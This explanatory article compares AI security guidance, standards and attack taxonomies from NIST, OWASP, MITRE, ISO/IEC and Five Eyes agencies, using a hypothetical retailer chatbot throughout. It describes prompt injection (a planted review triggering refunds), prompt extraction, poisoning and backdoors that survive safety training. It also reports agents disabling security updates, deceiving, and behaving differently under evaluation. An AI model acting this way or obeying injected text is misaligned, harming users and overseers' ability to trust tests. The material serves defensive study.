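# Overlap and Crosswalks among AI Security Guidance, Standards and Threat Taxonomies

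## What kinds of AI security document are there?

AI security guidance is published advice, most of it voluntary, on protecting AI systems from attack. Government agencies, standards bodies, research organizations and volunteer communities issue it, and their documents cover many of the same attacks under different names and at different levels of detail. Some of them also publish crosswalks, tables that link the entries in one document to those in another. People in the field call almost any structured AI security document a framework, whether it lists attacks, risks, requirements or safeguards.

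A hypothetical but typical case shows why the differences matter. A retailer runs a customer-service chatbot, built on a large language model, that reads product pages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Before signing a contract, a business customer asks for the retailer's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organizations manage AI. An auditor wants to know which safeguards from SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, protect the chatbot. The retailer's own security testers report their findings using the categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious risks in such software.

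Suppose the testers find that a sentence hidden in a product review makes the chatbot refund an order that nobody returned. This problem is the first item on the testers' list. The auditor would treat it as a question about the chatbot's permissions. For the certificate, it matters mainly as evidence of whether the retailer looks for such problems and deals with them.

### The basic attacks

Most of the documents cover the same few attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies them largely by when the attacker acts and what the attacker controls.

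In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, it might classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Attacks on deployed models can be lucrative. MITRE (2023), a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, cites losses of more than $77 million from an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system.

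Poisoning usually happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. In backdoor poisoning, the model works normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first examples of poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms and to 2008 attacks on spam filters.

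Model theft, which NIST classifies under model extraction, often requires only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out how the model is built or to train a copy. An attacker can also use the same access to try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct the data, or learn its general properties. If the retailer had trained its chatbot on old customer conversations, these attacks on the training data could expose the customers.

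Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the instructions arrive inside content the model reads, such as the product review in the retailer's case. The attacker needs no access to the training process, and a sentence in plain English can be enough to carry out the attack.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk and control

Security specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls, which people mix up in everyday speech. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm, such as someone planting instructions in a product review. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as a retailer's chatbot treating the text of a review as a command. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its size, so the retailer's risk depends on how many people will try the trick and how much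 money the chatbot can pay out. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve any refund above $50.

Those definitions follow the most common wordings in NIST's online glossary, which collects definitions from NIST's own publications, but the publications often define the same term differently. The glossary has more than twenty wordings for *threat*, and one of them, "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", is closer to the usual meaning of *risk*. Definitions of *vulnerability* range from an exploitable weakness to "the inability to withstand adversity". Most definitions of *risk* combine impact and likelihood, but one mentions only impact, and another, taken from an ISO guide, is "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would include good effects too. The definitions of *security control* vary less, and most describe safeguards or countermeasures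 that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. If one agency's publications vary this much, a reader comparing documents from several publishers cannot assume that they use a term in the same sense.

AI security documents also tend to limit "threat" to deliberate attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. ISO27001security's commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* criticizes the new international standard for AI threats for largely disregarding bugs, design flaws, power problems and insiders. A company that includes accidents in its risk register will therefore have entries with no counterpart in either Vassilev and colleagues' document or the standard.

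A document's title is also not a reliable guide to which of the four it lists. OWASP, a volunteer community best known for its work on web security, calls all ten of its entries risks. But the ten, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, include an attack (prompt injection), a weakness in the surrounding software (improper output handling) and a bad result (misinformation).

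### Seven kinds of document

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes. The NIST taxonomy gives each class a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and is meant to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. It is voluntary. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on AI agents, systems that act through tools and accounts as well as producing text. Comments close on December 18. The draft uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, because US agencies must now use it in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so a search for "AI" may find those but miss newer ones.

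A knowledge base of attacker behavior records what attackers do, with supporting evidence. The main example for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker). MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks. Knowledge bases of this kind grow as new attacks appear. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The same project began writing scripts that defenders can use to rehearse attacks. One of the first scenarios was prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, so the retailer's testers could try a scenario close to their own.

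A ranked risk list gives up completeness to set priorities. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026, and credits hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. The list explains each risk and gives attack scenarios and countermeasures. A development team with one free week can start with the top risk, which it can't do with NIST's taxonomy because that isn't ranked.

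Agency guidance is a government body's advice on what organizations should do. Examples include the machine-learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, one of the NIST profile's three focus areas covers organizations that bring an AI system into their environment, with customer service as one example.

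A guidance standard has passed through a recognized standards body's formal procedure but contains advice and no requirements. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that issue most joint technology standards, published ISO/IEC 27090 on October 14, 2026, about four years after work on it began. The Serbian standards institute (ISS), in *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives the standard's scope as helping organizations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI and describing how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each.

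A certifiable management-system standard sets requirements for how an organization runs itself. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, which includes identifying risks, assessing impacts, monitoring and continual improvement. Outside bodies audit organizations against it and issue certificates. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarizes the requirements those bodies must meet. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company's chatbot can still be manipulated by a planted review.

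That gap is an example of the wider distinction between process-based and outcome-based standards that Schiff (2026) draws in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. An auditor can fairly easily verify that an organization followed a procedure, but this may reward box-ticking. A performance target is closer to what the customer cares about, but it may be hard to audit and open to gaming.

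A control catalogue lists safeguards that an organization can choose from. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue for information systems in general. One of its controls, least privilege, limits each account to the access its tasks require. For the retailer, this would mean restricting which refunds the chatbot can issue. NIST is now preparing control overlays for AI, each of which selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* presents the plan, and in January 2026 NIST circulated an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast.

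Only one of the seven kinds leads to a certificate for the organization that uses it:

| Kind | Example | Issuer | Main reader | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy | NIST AI 100-2 | NIST | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | No |
| Knowledge base of attacker behavior | MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Security analysts, red teams, AI developers | No |
| Ranked risk list | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Developers, architects, security teams | No |
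| Agency guidance | Cyber AI Profile (draft) | NIST | Organizations that adopt AI or face AI-related cyber risk | No |
| Guidance standard | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Organizations of any size that develop or use AI | No |
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Managers in organizations that develop, provide or use AI | Yes |
| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 | NIST | Security staff and auditors | No; assessors check individual controls |

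### The general frameworks

Publishers often tie their AI security documents to broader frameworks that organizations already use. SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 42001 both serve in this way, and three others come up constantly:

- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary framework for AI risks of every sort, with four functions called govern, map, measure and manage; NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is under revision.
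- The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, arranges an organization's security work under six functions, which Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, gives as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.
- ISO/IEC 27001 is the management-system standard for information security, and Red Hat, a software company, likens its role there to that of ISO/IEC 42001 in AI.

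The two ISO/IEC management standards share a structure, so a company that already follows one can add the other to the same management system. The retailer may be able to provide much of what its customer wants by extending its existing paperwork.

These categories are less firm than a table makes them look. Schiff, whose chapter draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, classes both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for organizational processes, although only ISO/IEC 42001 has a certification scheme. Schiff also points out that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory in practice once a law refers to it, even if its text has not changed.

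### What a crosswalk is

A crosswalk links entries across two such documents. A very small one, between NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's list, might look like this:

| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) |
|---|---|
| NISTAML.018, Prompt Injection | No. 1, Prompt injection |
| NISTAML.013, Data Poisoning | No. 5, Data and model poisoning |

Even these two rows are not exact matches. NIST has a separate code for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, while OWASP's list of ten has a single entry for prompt injection, so the retailer's planted review belongs under a NIST code that the first row omits. In the second row, OWASP's entry is broader because NIST codes model poisoning separately from data poisoning. A two-column table doesn't show these mismatches, so some crosswalks also record the type of link in each row.

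Crosswalks go by several names. NIST calls links from its Cybersecurity Framework to other documents "informative references". It issued a guide to them in August 2026 and announced it in *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026). OWASP (2026) published a crosswalk from its generative-AI work to industry frameworks on September 1. For the AI RMF, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* collects tables from companies, standards groups and foreign governments. NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

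The retailer could use such tables immediately. Its testers record the refund trick once, under OWASP's first entry. One crosswalk maps that entry to NIST's codes, and a second, from attacks to controls, would point to the permissions the auditor is asking about. The tables would help less with the customer's certificate. A link to ISO/IEC 42001 can show where the finding belongs in the management system, but the certifier will still want to see who in the company received the testers' report and what they did about it.

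## Who publishes AI security guidance, and why does it overlap?

Much of the agency guidance comes from the "Five Eyes", an intelligence-sharing group made up of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. These governments have issued at least six joint papers on AI security since November 2023, often with other countries. Many of the same agencies signed all of the papers, so the papers can't overlap because the agencies were unaware of one another's work.

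### Six joint papers

The first was *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2023) announced it on November 26, 2023. The guidelines are for providers, meaning anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name, including companies that build on another firm's model. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, because users rarely know enough about a system to judge its risks. Seventeen outside organizations contributed, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

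Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led work on a paper for medium-sized businesses and larger organizations that use AI (ASD's ACSC, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, 2024). It covers systems that an organization hosts itself and systems that a supplier hosts (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). For more detail on attacks, ASD's ACSC refers readers to MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI RMF.

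*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), is for organizations that take a system someone else built and run it on their own premises or in a private cloud. It is not for organizations that only use a system others have deployed. NSA described the audience more narrowly in its press release (2024), as defense companies and owners of US national security systems.

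NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) followed in May 2025 and covers the data that organizations use to train and run AI. It focuses on data from outside suppliers, maliciously altered data, and data drift, which occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers.

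In December 2025 the agencies addressed operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in, for example, power stations and water plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from ASD's ACSC, gives two examples of dangers specific to that setting: a model of an industrial process that drifts over time, and the bypassing of a safety process.

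CISA (2026) announced the latest of the six, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), on May 1. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build or use AI agents. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) published its own advice on agents in cyber defense and referred readers to the joint paper for the risks.

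The number of signatories has ranged from six to 23. The four principles in the table's fifth row come from CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025).

| Date | Paper | Signatories | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | 23 agencies from 18 countries | Four stages: design; development; deployment; operation and maintenance |
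| January 2024 | Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | ASD's ACSC and 14 other agencies | Common threats, then mitigations |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies | Securing the deployment environment; protecting the AI system; operation and maintenance |
| May 2025 | AI Data Security | The April 2024 group without Canada | Ten practices, then three areas of data risk |
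| December 2025 | Principles for operational technology | The April 2024 group plus Germany and the Netherlands | Four principles, beginning with "Understand AI" |
| May 2026 | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | The April 2024 group without the FBI | Five categories of risk, then advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents |

The retailer with the refund chatbot could need up to five of these papers. It counts as a provider under the 2023 guidelines because the chatbot carries its name. Three more papers apply because it uses AI, holds customer data and runs a system that takes actions. The April 2024 paper applies only if the retailer runs the model on its own servers or in a private cloud. Only the paper on operational technology is clearly irrelevant.

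### The five risk categories for agents

In the 2026 paper ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals its identity. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it all.
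- Design and configuration risks come from decisions made before the agent starts work. One example is a system that checks permissions at startup and never again.
- Behavior risks include an agent that meets its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as turning off security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies also put deception here, along with prompt injection and poisoning.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. One agent's false output can become the next agent's input.
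- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which of them caused a mistake.

Several of these risks need no attacker. An agent that disables updates to keep a server running has malfunctioned, so this guidance covers it but NIST's attack taxonomy does not. The categories also overlap. The planted review that triggers a refund is a behavior risk because it manipulates the chatbot, and a privilege risk because the chatbot can issue refunds. If the retailer's software checks the chatbot's refund permission only at startup, it is a design risk too. The categories work well as a set of questions to ask about an agent, but they are hard to use for filing each incident in exactly one place.

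### What recurs and what is new

The papers of November 2023, April 2024 and May 2026 are useful to compare because all three cover deployment and operation. Each discusses access control, supply chains, logging and testing, and the later papers usually give more specific advice. The table gives examples.

| Subject | November 2023 | April 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Apply least privilege; restrict the actions an AI component can trigger | Require phishing-resistant logins; let only a few privileged users reach the model weights, under two-person control | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; check authorization at every request |
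| Supply chain | Treat imported models as untrusted code; scan and isolate them | Inspect imported models in a secure zone; get a threat model from the developer | Keep a registry of outside components; allow only approved tools and versions |
| Logging | Log inputs; watch outputs for changes in behavior | Log outputs, intermediate states and errors as well; automate alerts | Record tool calls, memory, reasoning and changes in privilege; deny agents write access to logs |
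| Testing | Benchmark and red-team before release | Bring in outside testers; run a full evaluation when the model changes | Test at several levels of autonomy, with and without other agents present |

Some of the repetition is nearly verbatim. In both 2023 and 2024, the agencies caution that attackers' methods and sophistication vary, so readers should weigh the advice against their own uses and threats.

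The main addition in April 2024 was detailed advice on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. NSA and its partners recommend storing them in an isolated vault or a dedicated hardware device, and disabling unneeded hardware connections. The guidance also includes a small crosswalk, because many of its recommendations are tagged with the code of a matching item in CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of basic protections for all organizations.

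Much of the new material in May 2026 concerns delegation. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organizations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, set time limits on delegated authority, and let people decide which actions need human approval. They recommend neutral descriptions for software tools because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They also note that some models behave differently during evaluations. This weakens the testing advice in all three papers because a system could pass a test and then act differently in use.

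The agencies relate some of the later papers to the earlier ones more clearly than others. In 2024 they described *Deploying AI Systems Securely* as an expansion of the deployment and operation sections of the 2023 guidelines, cited those guidelines beside individual recommendations, and referred readers to them for design and development. The 2025 data paper "builds upon" the 2024 one. In 2026 the agencies listed all three as further resources without explaining which parts of the earlier advice they had extended or changed.

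This matters for access control. In 2024 the agencies preferred attribute-based control, which can depend on circumstances such as the device and the time of day, to role-based control, which depends on a person's job. In 2026 they recommended role-based management for agents, with a fresh authorization check at each request. An organization could do both, but it can't tell from the 2026 paper whether the agencies still prefer attribute-based control in general.

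In the deployment section of the 2026 paper, the agencies recommend OWASP's generative-AI project and MITRE ATLAS as up-to-date risk taxonomies for agents, but they later caution that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list focus on language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents. They also want industries to build shared threat taxonomies and organizations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

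The agencies could have revised the first paper instead of publishing a new one. Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, wrote for the UK agency that it and CISA would review the guidelines regularly. The copy on the Australian agency's website, ASD's ACSC (2023), shows November 27, 2023 as both the first-published and last-updated date. The agencies may have reviewed the text without changing it, but they published their advice on agents as a separate document.

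### Eighteen initiatives

Companies, nonprofits and standards bodies add many more documents. In August, Taylor Roberts mapped 18 AI security initiatives for Zenity (2026) and found that seven were working on agents. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if readers see the subject as urgent and unsettled.

Four of the seven are industry or community groups: the Coalition for Secure AI, OWASP, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Cloud Security Alliance. The others are NIST's Agent Standards Initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance that Nvidia launched in July 2026, and TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Roberts found no working group that connects the six bodies outside China, although several share some corporate backers.

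Roberts recorded each initiative's stated aim, its founders and backers, and what it had produced so far, then assigned it to one or more subjects. Seven initiatives worked on standards for securing models and systems, two or three on certification and compliance, and only one on content moderation.

The total depends on what counts as security. Roberts left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open models jointly, because its purpose is to keep advanced AI from being concentrated in a few companies or countries. Roberts also counted initiatives rather than documents, and one group may have published a dozen papers and another none. Two groups that work on agent identity may also give compatible advice. The figure of seven is therefore good evidence that the field is crowded, but it doesn't establish that the standards will be incompatible, as Roberts predicts.

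Roberts also counted how many initiatives each company takes part in. Google and Microsoft are each in ten and Anthropic is in eight, which is unsurprising because they build many of the models these groups want to secure. Roberts warns against concluding that only a small group of companies takes part. The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 100 participating companies and excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has more than 50 general members, including a bank. Four of the newest efforts had no public membership list in August, so the company totals could change.

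The clearest duplication in Roberts's map is the name AI-ISAC, which two organizations use. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a body through which companies exchange news of attacks. One AI-ISAC is a nonprofit that already operates, and the other is a US government project that has not yet launched. The IT industry's long-established ISAC has argued publicly that a new one is unnecessary.

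### Why the documents multiply

The best-documented cause of the overlap is that the papers are written for different readers, whom the agencies name in each paper. It is reasonable to infer that this led the agencies to write separate papers instead of adding chapters to one. The agencies also have a duty to publish. NSA and its partners wrote the 2024 paper under their cybersecurity missions, which include responsibilities to "develop and issue cybersecurity specifications and mitigations". That duty remains even after another agency has covered the subject. The publishers also knew about each other's work. Claire W describes the 2023 guidelines as complementary to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and to a US executive order, with a narrower focus on cybersecurity.

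It is also well documented that lawmakers delegate detail, at least in general. Schiff argues that legislators leave the technical details of AI to standards bodies and other specialists because they lack the time and expertise to settle them, and because technology moves faster than legislation. Schiff cites a study of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, which found that more than 99% delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. Delegation on that scale long predates AI, so it can't by itself explain the recent surge. It also explains formal standards better than the joint papers, which the agencies wrote under their existing missions.

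A third cause is competition to write the definitive rules, which Schiff describes as a "regulatory arms race" among governments, companies and professional bodies. Governments want a reputation as technology hubs, companies want to head off stricter regulation, and whoever sets the technical benchmarks gains influence over the industry. Schiff supports this account with earlier scholarship and an analysis of incentives.

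Competition is an inferred motive for the security papers, and the evidence is mixed. The UK agency published the 2023 guidelines less than four weeks after the country hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and Claire W links the two. That fits a government that wants to lead. But 22 other agencies also put their names to the guidelines, and a country mainly interested in beating its rivals would have less reason to share the credit.

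Schiff counts AI standards and shows how varied they are, but does not test why organizations wrote them. The 517 entries come from the Alan Turing Institute's AI Standards Hub database. ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each account for more than 50. Some entries are successive versions of the same standard, and the database covers everything from speech recognition to self-driving vehicles, so the number of distinct security standards is much lower. A large total does not necessarily mean duplication. Schiff mentions a 2010 study that identified more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop. Schiff accepts that some variety is useful because sectors differ, and blames harmful variety on poor coordination and on organizations that try to shape the rules in their own favor.

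National control is easiest to see in China. According to Zenity, Chinese companies and research institutes draft the country's AI security standards through state bodies, with no meaningful channel to the other governments' efforts that Roberts tracked. The Chinese and other governments' efforts address the same technical problems on a similar schedule. The reason for the separation is not documented. Roberts describes how the Chinese system works but does not show that its leaders set out to diverge. India gives a clearer reason for having its own AI Safety Institute, which is that it wants more attention to testing in local languages and to places with limited resources.

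The agencies' wish to publish quickly is also an inference, although the dates support it. The threat standard ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, and the agencies issued all six joint papers in that time. They also had a reason to hurry. In the 2026 paper, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature and tell organizations to plan for agents to behave unexpectedly until the standards mature. But interim advice tends to stay in circulation. The agencies still list the 2023 guidelines, alongside later papers, as resources for people who deploy agents.

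## How do NIST and ISO classify attacks on AI systems?

NIST AI 100-2 and ISO/IEC 27090 cover many of the same attacks but have different purposes. The NIST document, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a free research survey that sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants and controls. ISO/IEC 27090 is a paid standard that lists threats and gives organizations advice on each.

### NIST's five dimensions

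Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The first division is between predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A spam filter is predictive, and the retailer's refund chatbot is generative. The division depends partly on use, because a company can give a language model a predictive task, such as judging whether a review is favorable.

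The stage is either training or deployment. Generative AI complicates this division because one company often trains a general model, a second trains it further for a particular job (fine-tuning), and a third builds it into a product. An attacker who tampers with the first company's data may affect products the first company has never seen.

There are four goals:

- Availability attacks stop other people from getting timely and reliable service.
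- Integrity attacks make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker.
- Privacy attacks obtain restricted information, including training data and the design of the model itself. Conventional security specialists would usually call this a breach of confidentiality.
- Misuse attacks get around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative system.

Attacks that use the same method can have different goals, as two poisoning attacks on spam filters show. In 2008, researchers planted spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter then blocked so much real mail that it became nearly useless, which makes this an availability attack. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail so that its filter would let later malicious messages through, which fits the integrity category.

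NIST's list of attacker capabilities for predictive AI has six entries. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send it queries. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can plant training examples but can't choose their labels. The list for generative AI has four entries: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model reads as it works. The attacker who planted the instruction in the retailer's product review had resource control.

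The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, through gray-box to black-box, where they know little or nothing. To make a model *f* put an image *x* into class *t*, a white-box attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, and can calculate from the model's parameters how each pixel affects the result. A black-box attacker has to estimate this from the model's outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find a change that works on it and try that change on the real target. Keeping a model secret therefore makes evasion harder but does not prevent it.

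### The attack classes

The index of the 2025 edition lists 23 attack classes. Each has a code that starts with "NISTAML", and the table gives the last three digits.

| Goal or route | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Model poisoning (011), clean-label poisoning (012), data poisoning (013), energy-latency (014) | Data poisoning (013), indirect prompt injection (015), prompt injection (018) |
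| Integrity | Clean-label poisoning (012), clean-label backdoor (021), evasion (022), backdoor poisoning (023), targeted poisoning (024), black-box evasion (025), model poisoning (026) | Data poisoning (013), indirect prompt injection (015), prompt injection (018), backdoor poisoning (023), targeted poisoning (024), misaligned outputs (027) |
| Privacy | Model extraction (031), reconstruction (032), membership inference (033), property inference (034) | Indirect prompt injection (015), prompt injection (018), backdoor poisoning (023), membership inference (033), prompt extraction (035), leaks from user interactions (036), training data attacks (037), data extraction (038), compromising connected resources (039) |
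| Misuse | None | Prompt injection (018) |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning (051) | Model poisoning (051) |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels on the training data. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only for a few chosen inputs. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume far more time and power than usual. The index lists the supply chain alongside attackers' goals, although the supply chain is a route into a system rather than a goal.

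Anyone building a crosswalk from these codes has to watch for irregularities. The refund trick is an integrity violation, but its code, 015, starts with the digits for availability. Indirect prompt injection has the same code under three goals, whereas model poisoning has three codes. The index lists model extraction only for predictive AI, although the text also describes extraction from commercial language models. The index omits 016 and 017, two codes in the text for indirect prompt injections that disrupt a service. When NIST announced the edition, it included evasion among the attacks on generative AI, but the index lists evasion only for predictive AI.

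### Classifying an attack on a phishing detector

One real attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. The detector combined several models that examined images of web pages, and it passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 cases that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had manipulated. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

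The five dimensions apply as follows:

1. **System:** The detector sorts pages into phishing and legitimate, so it is predictive.
2. **Stage:** The attackers altered pages that a finished model would examine. This is a deployment-time attack, which rules out poisoning.
3. **Goal:** They wanted phishing pages to pass as legitimate. They were not trying to shut the detector down or learn its secrets, so the goal is integrity.
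4. **Capability:** They controlled the inputs, which NIST calls testing data control.
5. **Knowledge:** Cropping and blurring require no knowledge of the model, so this was probably a black-box attack.

The result is evasion (code 022). The more specific code for black-box evasion, 025, covers attackers who query a model and learn from its answers. These attackers may have done that or may have guessed what would work, so 022 is the safer choice. They succeeded only in part, since the classifier marked the pages as uncertain rather than legitimate.

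Attacks with the same goal belong to different classes if they occur at different stages. In an attack on VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused the service to misclassify the family. This attack also targeted integrity, but it was poisoning because the attacker influenced the data the service learned from.

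### Prompt injection, supply chains and agents

Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any attack that the main user of a generative system carries out through queries. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. In a direct prompt injection, the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as the system prompt, in which a developer tells the model how to behave. The index puts all of these under "prompt injection".

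In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the main user is often the victim. The attacker might use hidden text to make a model complete a long task before it answers (availability), recommend a fraudulent product (integrity) or forward a user's emails to the attacker (privacy). These attacks work because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, exploits a similar flaw.

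Some direct attacks are simple. In one experiment, a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Supply chain attacks exploit a developer's dependence on other people's models and data. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning and additional safety training. Many large training datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy some of the domains and replace their content. Dataset publishers can guard against this by providing a cryptographic hash of each item, which lets downloaders check whether it has changed.

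NIST's taxonomy has no separate classification code for attacks on AI agents. Vassilev and colleagues cover agents in a short section, explaining that they are open to direct and indirect prompt injection, like other generative systems, but that their tools increase the potential harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or steal data from its environment. In March 2025, they described security research on agents as in its early stages.

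### What changed from the 2023 edition

NIST published the previous edition, labeled 2023, in January 2024. In it, Vassilev and colleagues called the fourth goal "abuse violations". This term applied whenever an attacker repurposed a generative system for their own objectives, such as fraud, malware, phishing or disinformation. In 2025 they replaced it with "misuse enablement", which covers only getting around the owner's technical restrictions.

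The change from "abuse" to "misuse" therefore also changes which attacks the category covers. If hidden text makes a chatbot send its user to a fake login page, that would have been abuse in the 2023 edition, but the 2025 edition treats it as an integrity violation. If a crosswalk links an entry to "abuse", someone needs to review the link, because changing the word to "misuse" could make it wrong. The 2025 edition still lists "abuse" as a keyword, although it is no longer the name of a goal.

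The 2025 edition added the index and its codes, along with sections on agents, real-world evasion and poisoning, and benchmarks that test how vulnerable a model is. In the slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) lists several purposes for the index, including precise references to individual attacks and support for companies that build compliance-checking products.

The 2025 edition dropped the 2023 edition's section on deserialization, the step in which software loads a saved model file. Several common file formats let an attacker hide code that runs during loading. Vassilev still warned of this danger in the 2025 presentation, but a company that relied only on that year's taxonomy could overlook this well-known attack through downloaded models.

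NIST's web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues lists two corrections. On April 1, 2025, NIST uploaded a new PDF with updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures for people who can't see them. On June 3, it noted an error on page x, where the index starts, and said it would fix it in a later revision. Anyone who copies the codes should check the correction first.

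NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but Vassilev's 2025 presentation listed the next edition only as "NIST AI 100-2e202X", without a date.

### Limits of the defenses

Vassilev and colleagues describe defenses against each main group of attacks and explain where they fall short. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defenses because they seem to work, and researchers have often broken them later. One team bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another defeated 13 defenses against evasion.

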